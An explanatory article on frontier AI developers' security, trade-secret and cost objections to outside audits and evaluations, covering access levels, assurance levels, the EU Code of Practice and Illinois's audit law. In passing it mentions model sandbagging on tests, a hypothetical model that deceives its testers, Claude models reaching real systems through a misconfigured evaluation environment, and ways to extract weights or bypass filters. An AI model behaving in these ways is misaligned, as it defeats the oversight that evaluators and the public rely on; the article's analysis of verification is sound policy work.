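# AI developers' security, secrecy and cost objections to outside verification of their safety claims

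## What outside verification asks of a developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They say that they have tested a new model for dangerous abilities, that filters stop it from helping someone build a weapon, and that thieves cannot easily reach its weights (the numbers learned in training; anyone who copies them can run the model). Most people outside these companies have to take such safety claims on trust. In outside verification, someone the developer does not control checks the claims. An evaluator tests the model. An auditor uses non-public information to judge the company's claims and practices against a stated standard, and may also read its records and interview its staff.

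### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that other people can test against evidence. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. The paper gives the example of airline passengers, who trust a manufacturer because of the norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google and Intel, so the demand came partly from within the industry.

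They recommended ten mechanisms:

1. third-party auditing;
2. red team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws;
3. bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety problems;
4. sharing of AI incidents between organisations;
5. audit trails that log how a company built and used a system;
6. research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs;
7. privacy-preserving machine learning;
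8. secure hardware for AI, including secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that the machine's operator cannot see into;
9. precise measurement of the computing power a project uses;
10. public funding of computing power for academics, so that they can test industry's claims.

The report already contained two of the objections that developers would later press. It called their worries about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse "justifiable", but said these become a problem when developers use them to evade scrutiny. It proposed giving auditors privileged and secured access to the private material. It also anticipated that companies would weigh openness about computing power against commercial secrecy, and suggested that an auditor might see figures the public would not.

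They were less sure about cost. The audited company, the larger firms in the industry or the taxpayer would have to pay for audits, and the authors proposed a task force to work out who. Secure enclaves can also reduce performance. In one test they cited, training a small image-recognition model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and the finished model was slightly less accurate. These losses were modest, but the test used ordinary processors. Specialised AI chips would need new security engineering with every new design.

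Brundage, Avin and colleagues also conceded that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, while the public mostly cares about the broad ones. An evaluator can check a model's score on a particular safety test, but nobody can check the claim "this model is safe" in the same way.

### How deep an evaluator may look

Requests for access vary widely in what they would expose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort them into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

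With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. A generous developer also shares the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), lets the evaluator switch off the safety filters, and supplies a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Such testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much weaker at proving that the model lacks one, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions and the result depends on how skilfully they ask.

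With grey-box access, an evaluator may see some of the model's internal activity and its log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, training it further on data they choose, to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Suppose a model would give a certain dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks a thousand times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

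White-box access covers all of the model's internal activity, the training signals that show how changes to its weights would change its outputs, and the filters themselves. Evaluators can then search for behaviour that no question has elicited, including sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had been given this access to a closed commercial model. A developer can provide it without handing over a copy of the weights, by keeping them on its own servers and running the evaluator's tools through an interface.

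Evaluators also need time and information. An evaluator who has a week will mostly find the obvious problems, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about that long. An evaluator who does not know what the company's own tests found may repeat them badly. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine the three kinds of model access with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information. They consider the middle combination, grey-box access with substantial information, clearly feasible for companies today.

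### How much confidence an audit deserves

An auditor with deep access to one model can still be badly informed about the company. Customers may be using a different model, or the company may be running a riskier, unaudited one internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

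| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks | Black-box access to versions of one system; written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
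| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
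| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion; compromised chip supply chains; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

The levels differ mostly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-4 the auditor assumes, as an arms-control inspector would, that the company may be lying.

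Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They do not yet ask companies to accept surprise inspections or white-box access to every model, so objections to those measures do not apply to their current recommendations. Even so, they found that the best outside assessments at the time lacked features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

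### Publishing information and showing it to an inspector

Much of the argument depends on the difference between public disclosure and confidential inspection, which are easily confused. Public disclosure lets anyone read the information, including competitors and criminals. In a confidential inspection, an outsider bound to secrecy sees the information and publishes only conclusions.

Illinois will require public disclosure through a transparency report for each new frontier model. The developer must post the report on its website, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also allowed confidential inspection by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the material they shared included several versions of the filters that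 guard their models, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known vulnerabilities. This material helped the testers find weaknesses, but it would have been reckless to publish it.

A reason not to publish something is therefore not enough to justify keeping it from an auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, and treat this as a reason to have auditors. Auditing has different risks, since an auditor can leak information, be hacked or later work for a rival, but a developer can do more to limit these than the risks of publication.

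### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security, issued in July 2025, for providers of models that pose "systemic risk". In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs who led its drafting describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs commits to bringing in independent outside evaluators and giving them adequate access, information, time and resources.

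Charnock and colleagues say this means evaluation teams should get training data, test sets and past evaluation results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method, and that most evaluations should be given at least 20 business days. For monitoring after release, they say outside evaluators should also have the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, together with their chains of thought. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the company must submit a report covering the external evaluations before it releases the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it shows either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

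The Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying how deep that access must go. Charnock and colleagues read black-box access as the minimum because it matches current best practice, but they admit that others may read the text differently. The chapter itself, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives some support to a stricter reading. Its signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which Charnock and colleagues classify as grey-box access.

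### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires independent audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law in the United States to do so. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, though CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the trade association TechNet was still objecting to the audits in committee on May 20. California and New York have similar laws that do not require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers there need only describe how they use third parties.

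The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year. The term covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets that description, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

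The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, although Latham & Watkins describe the audit as covering the Act's requirements in general. That section obliges a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The section also covers transparency reports and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor therefore checks whether the company did what it promised and published what it had to, but does not judge whether the model is safe.

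To do this, the auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove documents, restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read the documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. The clause does not mention model weights or any level of access to the model. An audit on these terms could resemble the organisational half of AAL-2, focusing on documents and internal controls, with little or no testing of the model.

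The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Unredacted reports that are sent to the state are exempt from public-records requests. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty in court.

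### The objections

Developers and their trade associations have five main objections to such demands. They argue that every outsider with deep access to a model gives thieves another way to reach its weights. An evaluator who learns how a company builds and trains its models could pass trade secrets to a competitor. Leaked details of dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them could help someone cause serious harm. Audits and evaluations take money and skilled staff, perhaps more than their results are worth. Finally, a developer that has to wait for an outsider to finish may lose ground to rivals that do not.

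## The objection that outside access lets model weights be stolen

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, so developers also have a strong financial reason to control access to the weights. Only developers that keep their models closed can raise this objection, because published weights are already available for anyone to download.

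As an argument against outside verification, it needs three premises:

1. A useful check requires the weights, or information from which someone could rebuild them.
2. Each outsider with that access makes theft materially more likely.
3. The loss from a theft would outweigh what the check achieves.

The objection fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if evaluators can do their work without being able to copy the weights, it doesn't matter how valuable the weights are.

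### Which checks need a model's internals

Many checks don't involve access to the weights, including black-box testing and the largely document-based audit that Illinois will require. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and that going no further avoids some of the risks of deeper access. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a system discriminates unlawfully, and who may need only inputs and outputs. People who wrote to the agency about malicious use of advanced models thought that evaluators would need much more.

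*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for deeper access. It compared ten ways of testing a model. Four need only an ordinary query interface: standard test sets, handwritten attacks, automated searches that use only the model's answers, and attacks developed on an openly available model and then tried on the closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had been developed on open models in this way. A fifth method uses the model's log-probabilities to guide an automated search.

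The other five need the model's internals. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate how a small change to a question would change the answer, instead of guessing. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity, study what that activity represents, or fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box evaluator can only collect answers and look for flattery. An evaluator who can read the internal activity can test whether it represents the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to them.

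The best tests need access to a model's internals, but Casper and colleagues distinguish using the weights from possessing them. All ten kinds of test remain possible under what they call "de facto white-box" access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers. Of the entries in their comparison, only copying the parameters, which isn't a test, requires unrestricted access.

Rebuilding the weights is a harder problem. A language model calculates its scores for many thousands of possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers. An evaluator who collects enough of these scores can work out the length of that list, and may be able to recover much of the last layer of weights, which turns the list into scores. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in 2024 that they could steal part of a commercial model through its public interface. Charnock and colleagues warn that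 activations and gradients might reveal still more, possibly including weights. Casper and colleagues add that banning the transfer of weights is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless to share, while certain combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct the model's weights. They suggest letting developers challenge particular requests and have someone adjudicate them.

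The first premise is therefore false for document audits and for most black-box testing. It is partly true for the deepest tests, because nobody has designed an interface that is flexible enough for rigorous auditing and certain to leak nothing. Casper and colleagues called the design of such an interface an open area of research in 2024. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that white-box access carried the greatest security risk, but that developers could reduce it.

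When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it instead argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. A developer that accepts Google's claim has little reason to worry about theft through auditors, because they could do their job from outside.

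### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, set up a taskforce on how developers could safely give evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) presents the results. It draws on 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025, where evaluators and security specialists met staff from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Google supported the project and has an interest in the subject, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

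Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories:

- model theft, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about how a company built its model to build a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour;
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safety controls;
- accidental exposure;
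- credential compromise, where an attacker obtains an evaluator's login;
- access persistence, where the login still works after the evaluation has ended.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. A matrix then rates how far each kind of access contributes to each risk. Two of its columns bear on whether an outsider could end up with the model:

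| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers, log-probabilities and reasoning | Medium | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium |
| Internals, to change | Medium | Not applicable |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Training data | Not applicable | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium |
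| Connected tools and software | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low |

A "high" rating means that the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. The rating doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and it doesn't depend on who has the access. The matrix can therefore help a developer choose safeguards for a particular evaluation, but it can't establish that evaluators make theft materially more likely, because it contains no estimate of how often they would steal anything or enable someone else to.

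Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are indicative, that some of the threats are hypothetical, and that their examples need not come from evaluations. Most of the examples do not come from evaluations, including a criminal chatbot built from an openly available model and a security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is why even query access is rated "medium" for theft risk. But the allegation concerned the commercial interface that any OpenAI customer can use, and a few evaluators who see the same answers as millions of customers add almost nothing to that risk. Log-probabilities and the model's raw reasoning are more useful for distillation, so the developer has more reason to limit how many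 queries evaluators can send if they also see these.

### Leaks and thefts on record

One example in the RUSI paper does involve people a developer had allowed to study its model. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers it approved case by case, who could download the weights to their own machines. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone soon posted a link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended the release strategy. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had been described as the first of its kind from a major technology firm, and that Meta would continue its open research.

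That June the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said the release seemed to have had minimal protections and that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them access through an interface or a restricted environment on Meta's systems.

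The senators' last question shows why the LLaMA case is a weak argument against evaluators. The case is good evidence that weights leak once a developer sends copies to many outsiders, since Meta had no way to recall them, but it has little bearing on evaluators who work on the developer's servers and never receive a copy.

A closer case came in April 2026 and involved Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor,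 an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. The group could use the model, but the article doesn't suggest that the group obtained its weights.

There is no publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights through an evaluator, but this is only mildly reassuring. Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose little about such incidents and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them. Developers have also rarely, if ever, allowed white-box access, so most evaluators could not have taken the weights.

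Developers already face similar risks from their own employees. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, alleging that the employee took information about the hardware and software used in the data centres where Google trains AI models.

Ordinary suppliers also create security risks. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft that connects to customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to extract large volumes of data. An Anthropic contractor left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone, though there is no evidence of malicious use. None of these cases involved model weights.

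Companies accept such risks because they can't operate without staff and suppliers, and they could accept similar risks from evaluators. A developer can fairly answer that evaluators would add to the existing risk, since they wouldn't replace any employees or suppliers. The strength of the objection then depends on how much risk they add.

### How much risk ten evaluators add

Nobody has published a measured rate at which evaluators or staff steal model weights, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1,000 employees can reach the weights, and that each has a 0.01% chance per year of stealing them or letting a thief in. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. If the company then admits ten evaluators, each ten times as risky as an employee (0.1%), the total rises to about 10.4%.

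At a second company, only 20 employees have access to the weights. Its risk starts at about 0.2%, and adding the same ten evaluators raises it to about 1.2%.

| Employees who can reach the weights | Yearly risk without evaluators | With ten evaluators at 0.1% each | With ten evaluators at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The evaluators add about one percentage point of risk at both companies. That raises the risk by only about a tenth at the company with 1,000 insiders, but multiplies it by six at the company with 20. The objection is therefore strongest for the developer with the best security, and weak for a company that already lets 1,000 people near its weights. A company that has spent years cutting that number to 20 has a legitimate complaint if a law makes it add ten outsiders.

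The last column shows the risk of theft if safeguards make an evaluator no riskier than an employee. Even at the well-secured company, it rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The calculation leaves out hackers who need no insider's help. Including them would raise the starting risk and make the evaluators' share of the total smaller. The calculation also treats the ten evaluators as independent. If they all work for one firm and keep their credentials on the same network, a single break-in could compromise all ten, so the number of firms matters more than the number of people. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that every evaluator can access the weights, but black-box evaluators and document auditors cannot.

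*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic opened its premises to six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and gave them access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. An employee's access need not include the weights, but Anthropic evidently thought it could manage whatever risk the six evaluators bring. However, Anthropic itself chose METR, and a developer might reasonably worry more about an auditor someone else had picked.

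### Safeguards, and evaluators' own security

Most ways to lower the risk of theft through an evaluator are ordinary security practice. The simplest is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues propose secure research environments there for anyone who needs unrestricted white-box access. They compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit facilities in person. For remote work, they describe giving evaluators complete access to a mock model, so they can design tests on it and then submit them to run on the real one.

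Developers can also limit what an evaluator's account permits and how long it lasts. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person's task requires, personnel screening, and logs of who connected and what they did. Hurel and colleagues would add hardware security keys and an assessment of the evaluator's own security before access begins. Some of these measures address failures that have already happened; a physical key, for instance, is harder to share on an online forum than a password.

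Read-only access, another common suggestion, protects against theft less than it seems to. It stops an evaluator from tampering with the model, which is why Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. But a thief only needs to read the weights to copy them, so reading has the higher theft risk rating in the RUSI matrix. Restricting what can leave the machine is more useful. If an evaluator's program runs where the weights are, and the evaluator can take away only the results, there is far less opportunity to copy the model. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs might eventually strengthen this restriction.

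Developers reply that evaluators are often less well defended than they are, and a determined thief will look for the weakest way in. Recent events partly support them. The Mythos group got in through a contractor's credentials. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. ComplexDiscovery reports that the same firm, Irregular, ran the environments behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but they show that a specialist security tester can make basic mistakes and that several developers may depend on the same tester.

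The risk of theft is a strong reason not to let evaluators hold weights on their own systems, but a weaker reason to keep them off the developer's systems, where the developer's security applies. Someone could still steal an evaluator's login and do anything the evaluator could do, so the limits on each account matter more than the evaluator's good character.

Casper and colleagues doubt that, without legal backing, developers could get outside evaluators to follow security rules as reliably as employees do. Financial auditors in the United States have to register with an oversight board and meet its standards, and regulators can act against those who misuse what they learn. Casper and colleagues think similar enforcement could reduce the risk of leaks from AI auditors to about the level that employees pose. AI evaluation is still far from such a system. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture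 on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see.

### Whether the loss would outweigh the check

The harm from a theft could far exceed the price of training another model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned large language models on a small number of harmful examples and almost entirely undid their safety measures. Anyone who has the weights can do this, and the developer can't patch the stolen copy, cut off its users or get it back.

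But the more dangerous a theft would be, the more useful it is to know what a thief could do with the model, so a developer that calls its weights too dangerous to lose is also giving a reason to test the model in depth. One respondent quoted by NTIA argued that auditors need resources to simulate the access of an attacker who had stolen the model's architecture and parameters. Such a test would have to include fine-tuning, since a thief would try it.

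An audit can also reduce the risk of theft if it covers the company's security. In the invented example, the ten evaluators add about as much risk as 100 employees. If they persuade the first company to withdraw access from 100 of the 1,000 people who have it, the total risk falls back to about 9.5%, its level before the audit. The company with 20 insiders can't offset the added risk this way, because its entire staff accounts for only 0.2%. It would benefit only if the auditors found another weakness, such as a way for outside hackers to get in.

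The developer would also bear the commercial loss if someone stole the model, while much of the benefit of a good check goes to the public, who would otherwise be exposed to a danger the company had missed. A developer can therefore sincerely judge that the risk of outside access isn't worth taking and still be wrong about what is best for everyone.

Some models need deeper checks than others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step-change, or where privacy-preserving tools can support it. So the models that most need a deep check are also those whose theft would do the most damage. The case for access to these models depends mainly on whether evaluators can work on the developer's machines without being able to take the weights.

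## The objection that verification gives away trade secrets

Developers object that auditors would learn their trade secrets. A competitor that learned how a developer chose its training data, or which expensive experiments had failed, could improve its own models even without a copy of the developer's model.

The trade-secret objection succeeds only if the information is really secret, the auditor needs it, and showing it to the auditor would destroy its value. Unlike publication, a confidential inspection usually doesn't destroy a secret's value, although it is harder to keep ideas from spreading than files.

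### What counts as a trade secret

California and federal law define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that a company often finds out only in court whether something qualifies. Until then, it has an incentive to treat doubtful information as secret.

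Almost anything can qualify as a trade secret. For an AI company, Hattingh's examples include a model's architecture, training data and computing power, as well as research ideas and failed experiments. Failed experiments count because a rival that knows about them can avoid repeating them. Even a developer's pursuit of a certain ability may be a trade secret. Companies in other industries have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, figures on workforce diversity, and algorithms that courts use in sentencing.

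The definition also covers test procedures, which can make safety claims harder to verify. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer might then remove the whole procedure from its published safety document and still comply with the law, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good.

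Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that details are easier to claim as trade secrets than general descriptions, which give competitors little to copy. For example, a company with a secret rule for filtering its data can disclose that it filters the data without revealing the rule.

### What an auditor needs to see

NTIA notes that a rigorous inquiry could involve a company's design decisions and governance controls, as well as its data and parts of the model. Few audits would need all of these. As a rough guide, an auditor's needs and a competitor's interests overlap as follows:

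| Information | Why a competitor would want it | When an auditor would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training methods | To build a similar model for less money | For white-box tests, or to check claims about how the company trained the model |
| Training data | To find sources it has missed | To see whether test questions were in the data, or whether someone planted harmful material there |
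| Failed experiments | To avoid repeating them | When a safety measure failed, but rarely when an attempt to improve performance did |
| Safety tests and their results | To copy an efficient test | In nearly every audit |
| Plans for future models | To anticipate the company's products | To check that the company isn't hiding a risky model |

An auditor needs some trade secrets, but mostly ones about testing. The auditor often does not need to know the methods that make a model more capable. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model did well on a safety test because the questions were in its training data. The auditor needs a reliable search of the data for those questions, but does not need to know where the company got the rest.

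The overlap between what an auditor sees and what a company keeps secret grows with the assurance level. An AAL-3 auditor, who looks for undisclosed training runs, could hardly avoid learning a good deal about the company's research. The secrecy objection is therefore stronger against AAL-3 than against the much narrower Illinois audit.

### Showing a secret without losing it

Every trade secret in a large company is known to some of its employees, and it remains a secret because they have a duty not to reveal it. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from a lawsuit against California, describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, protects its training data on this basis. Staff sign confidentiality terms, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project no longer requires it. Giving an auditor access on the same terms would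 not end the secrecy, just as hiring a new engineer does not.

Courts similarly use protective orders, which typically let the other side's lawyers examine secret material but forbid them to pass it on. xAI cites such orders covering training data, including one in a case against OpenAI, as evidence that the data is valuable. A company has more reason to distrust lawyers who are suing it than an auditor. The orders support xAI's claim, but they also suggest that outsiders can inspect a trade secret without making it public.

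Regulators can also keep trade secrets confidential. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report price and cost information to a state agency, which may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By the time of the ruling, manufacturers had filed thousands of claimed trade secrets, and both sides agreed that the agency had never published one. The state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced this restraint, so the record is weak evidence of what an agency would do when nobody is suing it.

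Developers reply, with good reason, that confidentiality protects files better than ideas. Suppose a researcher finds a small change to the training process that cuts its cost by a tenth. Someone could explain the change in a sentence, and a rival about to spend $1 billion on a training run would save $100 million by learning it. The safeguards that stop an evaluator from taking weights off a machine are useless here, and a ban on notes does little because the evaluator can remember the sentence. Once a competitor learns about the change, the leak can't be undone.

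Suing after a leak may not help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed, for the second time, xAI's claim that OpenAI poached its employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. According to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies turn to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual-property law gives them relatively little protection.

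But the same lawsuit also shows that ideas already move easily between rivals when engineers change jobs. An engineer who helped to build a model will usually know far more about how to build another than an auditor who has spent a few months with its safety records. The auditor still adds to the risk, but in most cases probably not by much. The added risk is larger when an auditor has seen the training methods of two competitors and still works for both.

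### An auditor who serves two rivals

Suppose an auditor visits one developer in the spring and its main competitor in the autumn. At the first developer, the auditor learns that a particular mix of training data made the model much better at mathematics but also more likely to deceive its testers. The competitor is struggling with mathematics and hasn't thought of this mix.

An auditor who tells a competitor the first company's secrets breaches its contract, and the first company can sue. A careless question would be harder to deal with. If the auditor asked whether the competitor had checked for deception after using a kind of data that the first company uses, the competitor's engineers would learn a new idea. The auditor may have meant only to be thorough, and the first company would struggle to prove a leak. The competitor could also hire the auditor a year later.

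Yet auditors are useful partly because they learn from one client what to look for at the next. If they have found a way around one company's filters, they ought to try it on the next company's. A contract that stopped them from using anything they had learned would make them start every audit from scratch.

A sensible contract could let auditors reuse their own test methods and general knowledge of how models fail, while forbidding them to reveal how a client trains its models. That line is hard to draw in the invented case because the failure is tied to the training method. The auditor could ask the competitor how it checks for deception after any change in its data. That question is less precise and might miss the problem, but it doesn't reveal the data mixture.

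An auditing firm could also assign separate teams to the two companies and bar anyone who has seen one developer's training methods from working on or for the other for a fixed period. Large accounting firms routinely audit competitors, although accounts are less useful to a rival than a training method. The practical obstacle is a shortage of specialists. One firm, Irregular, ran test environments for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and a small firm may not have enough people for three separate teams. A ban on financial interests in the client, like the one in Illinois, doesn't prevent secrets from passing between rivals, because an auditor can serve both without a financial interest in either.

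The two-rivals case is a good reason to limit who sees training methods, and perhaps to let a developer reject an auditor who is working for its closest competitor. But in an audit of safety tests and decision records, the auditor may never see those methods, so the case is a poor reason to refuse one.

### When forced publication takes property

If a law makes a company publish a trade secret, the information is no longer secret and competitors can use it. This raises a constitutional problem in the United States because the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property.

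Monsanto, a pesticide manufacturer, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its products, and the agency had assured the company that it would not publish the data. A later law let the agency publish such data to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. As Hattingh recounts, the Court held that publishing the data submitted under those assurances would be a taking. Data that Monsanto submitted after the law changed had no such protection, because the company then knew that the agency could publish them.

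The case also supports confidential inspection. Monsanto had already shown its data to a government agency, and the Court still found that publishing the data could take Monsanto's property. Showing the data to the agency therefore had not ended their secrecy.

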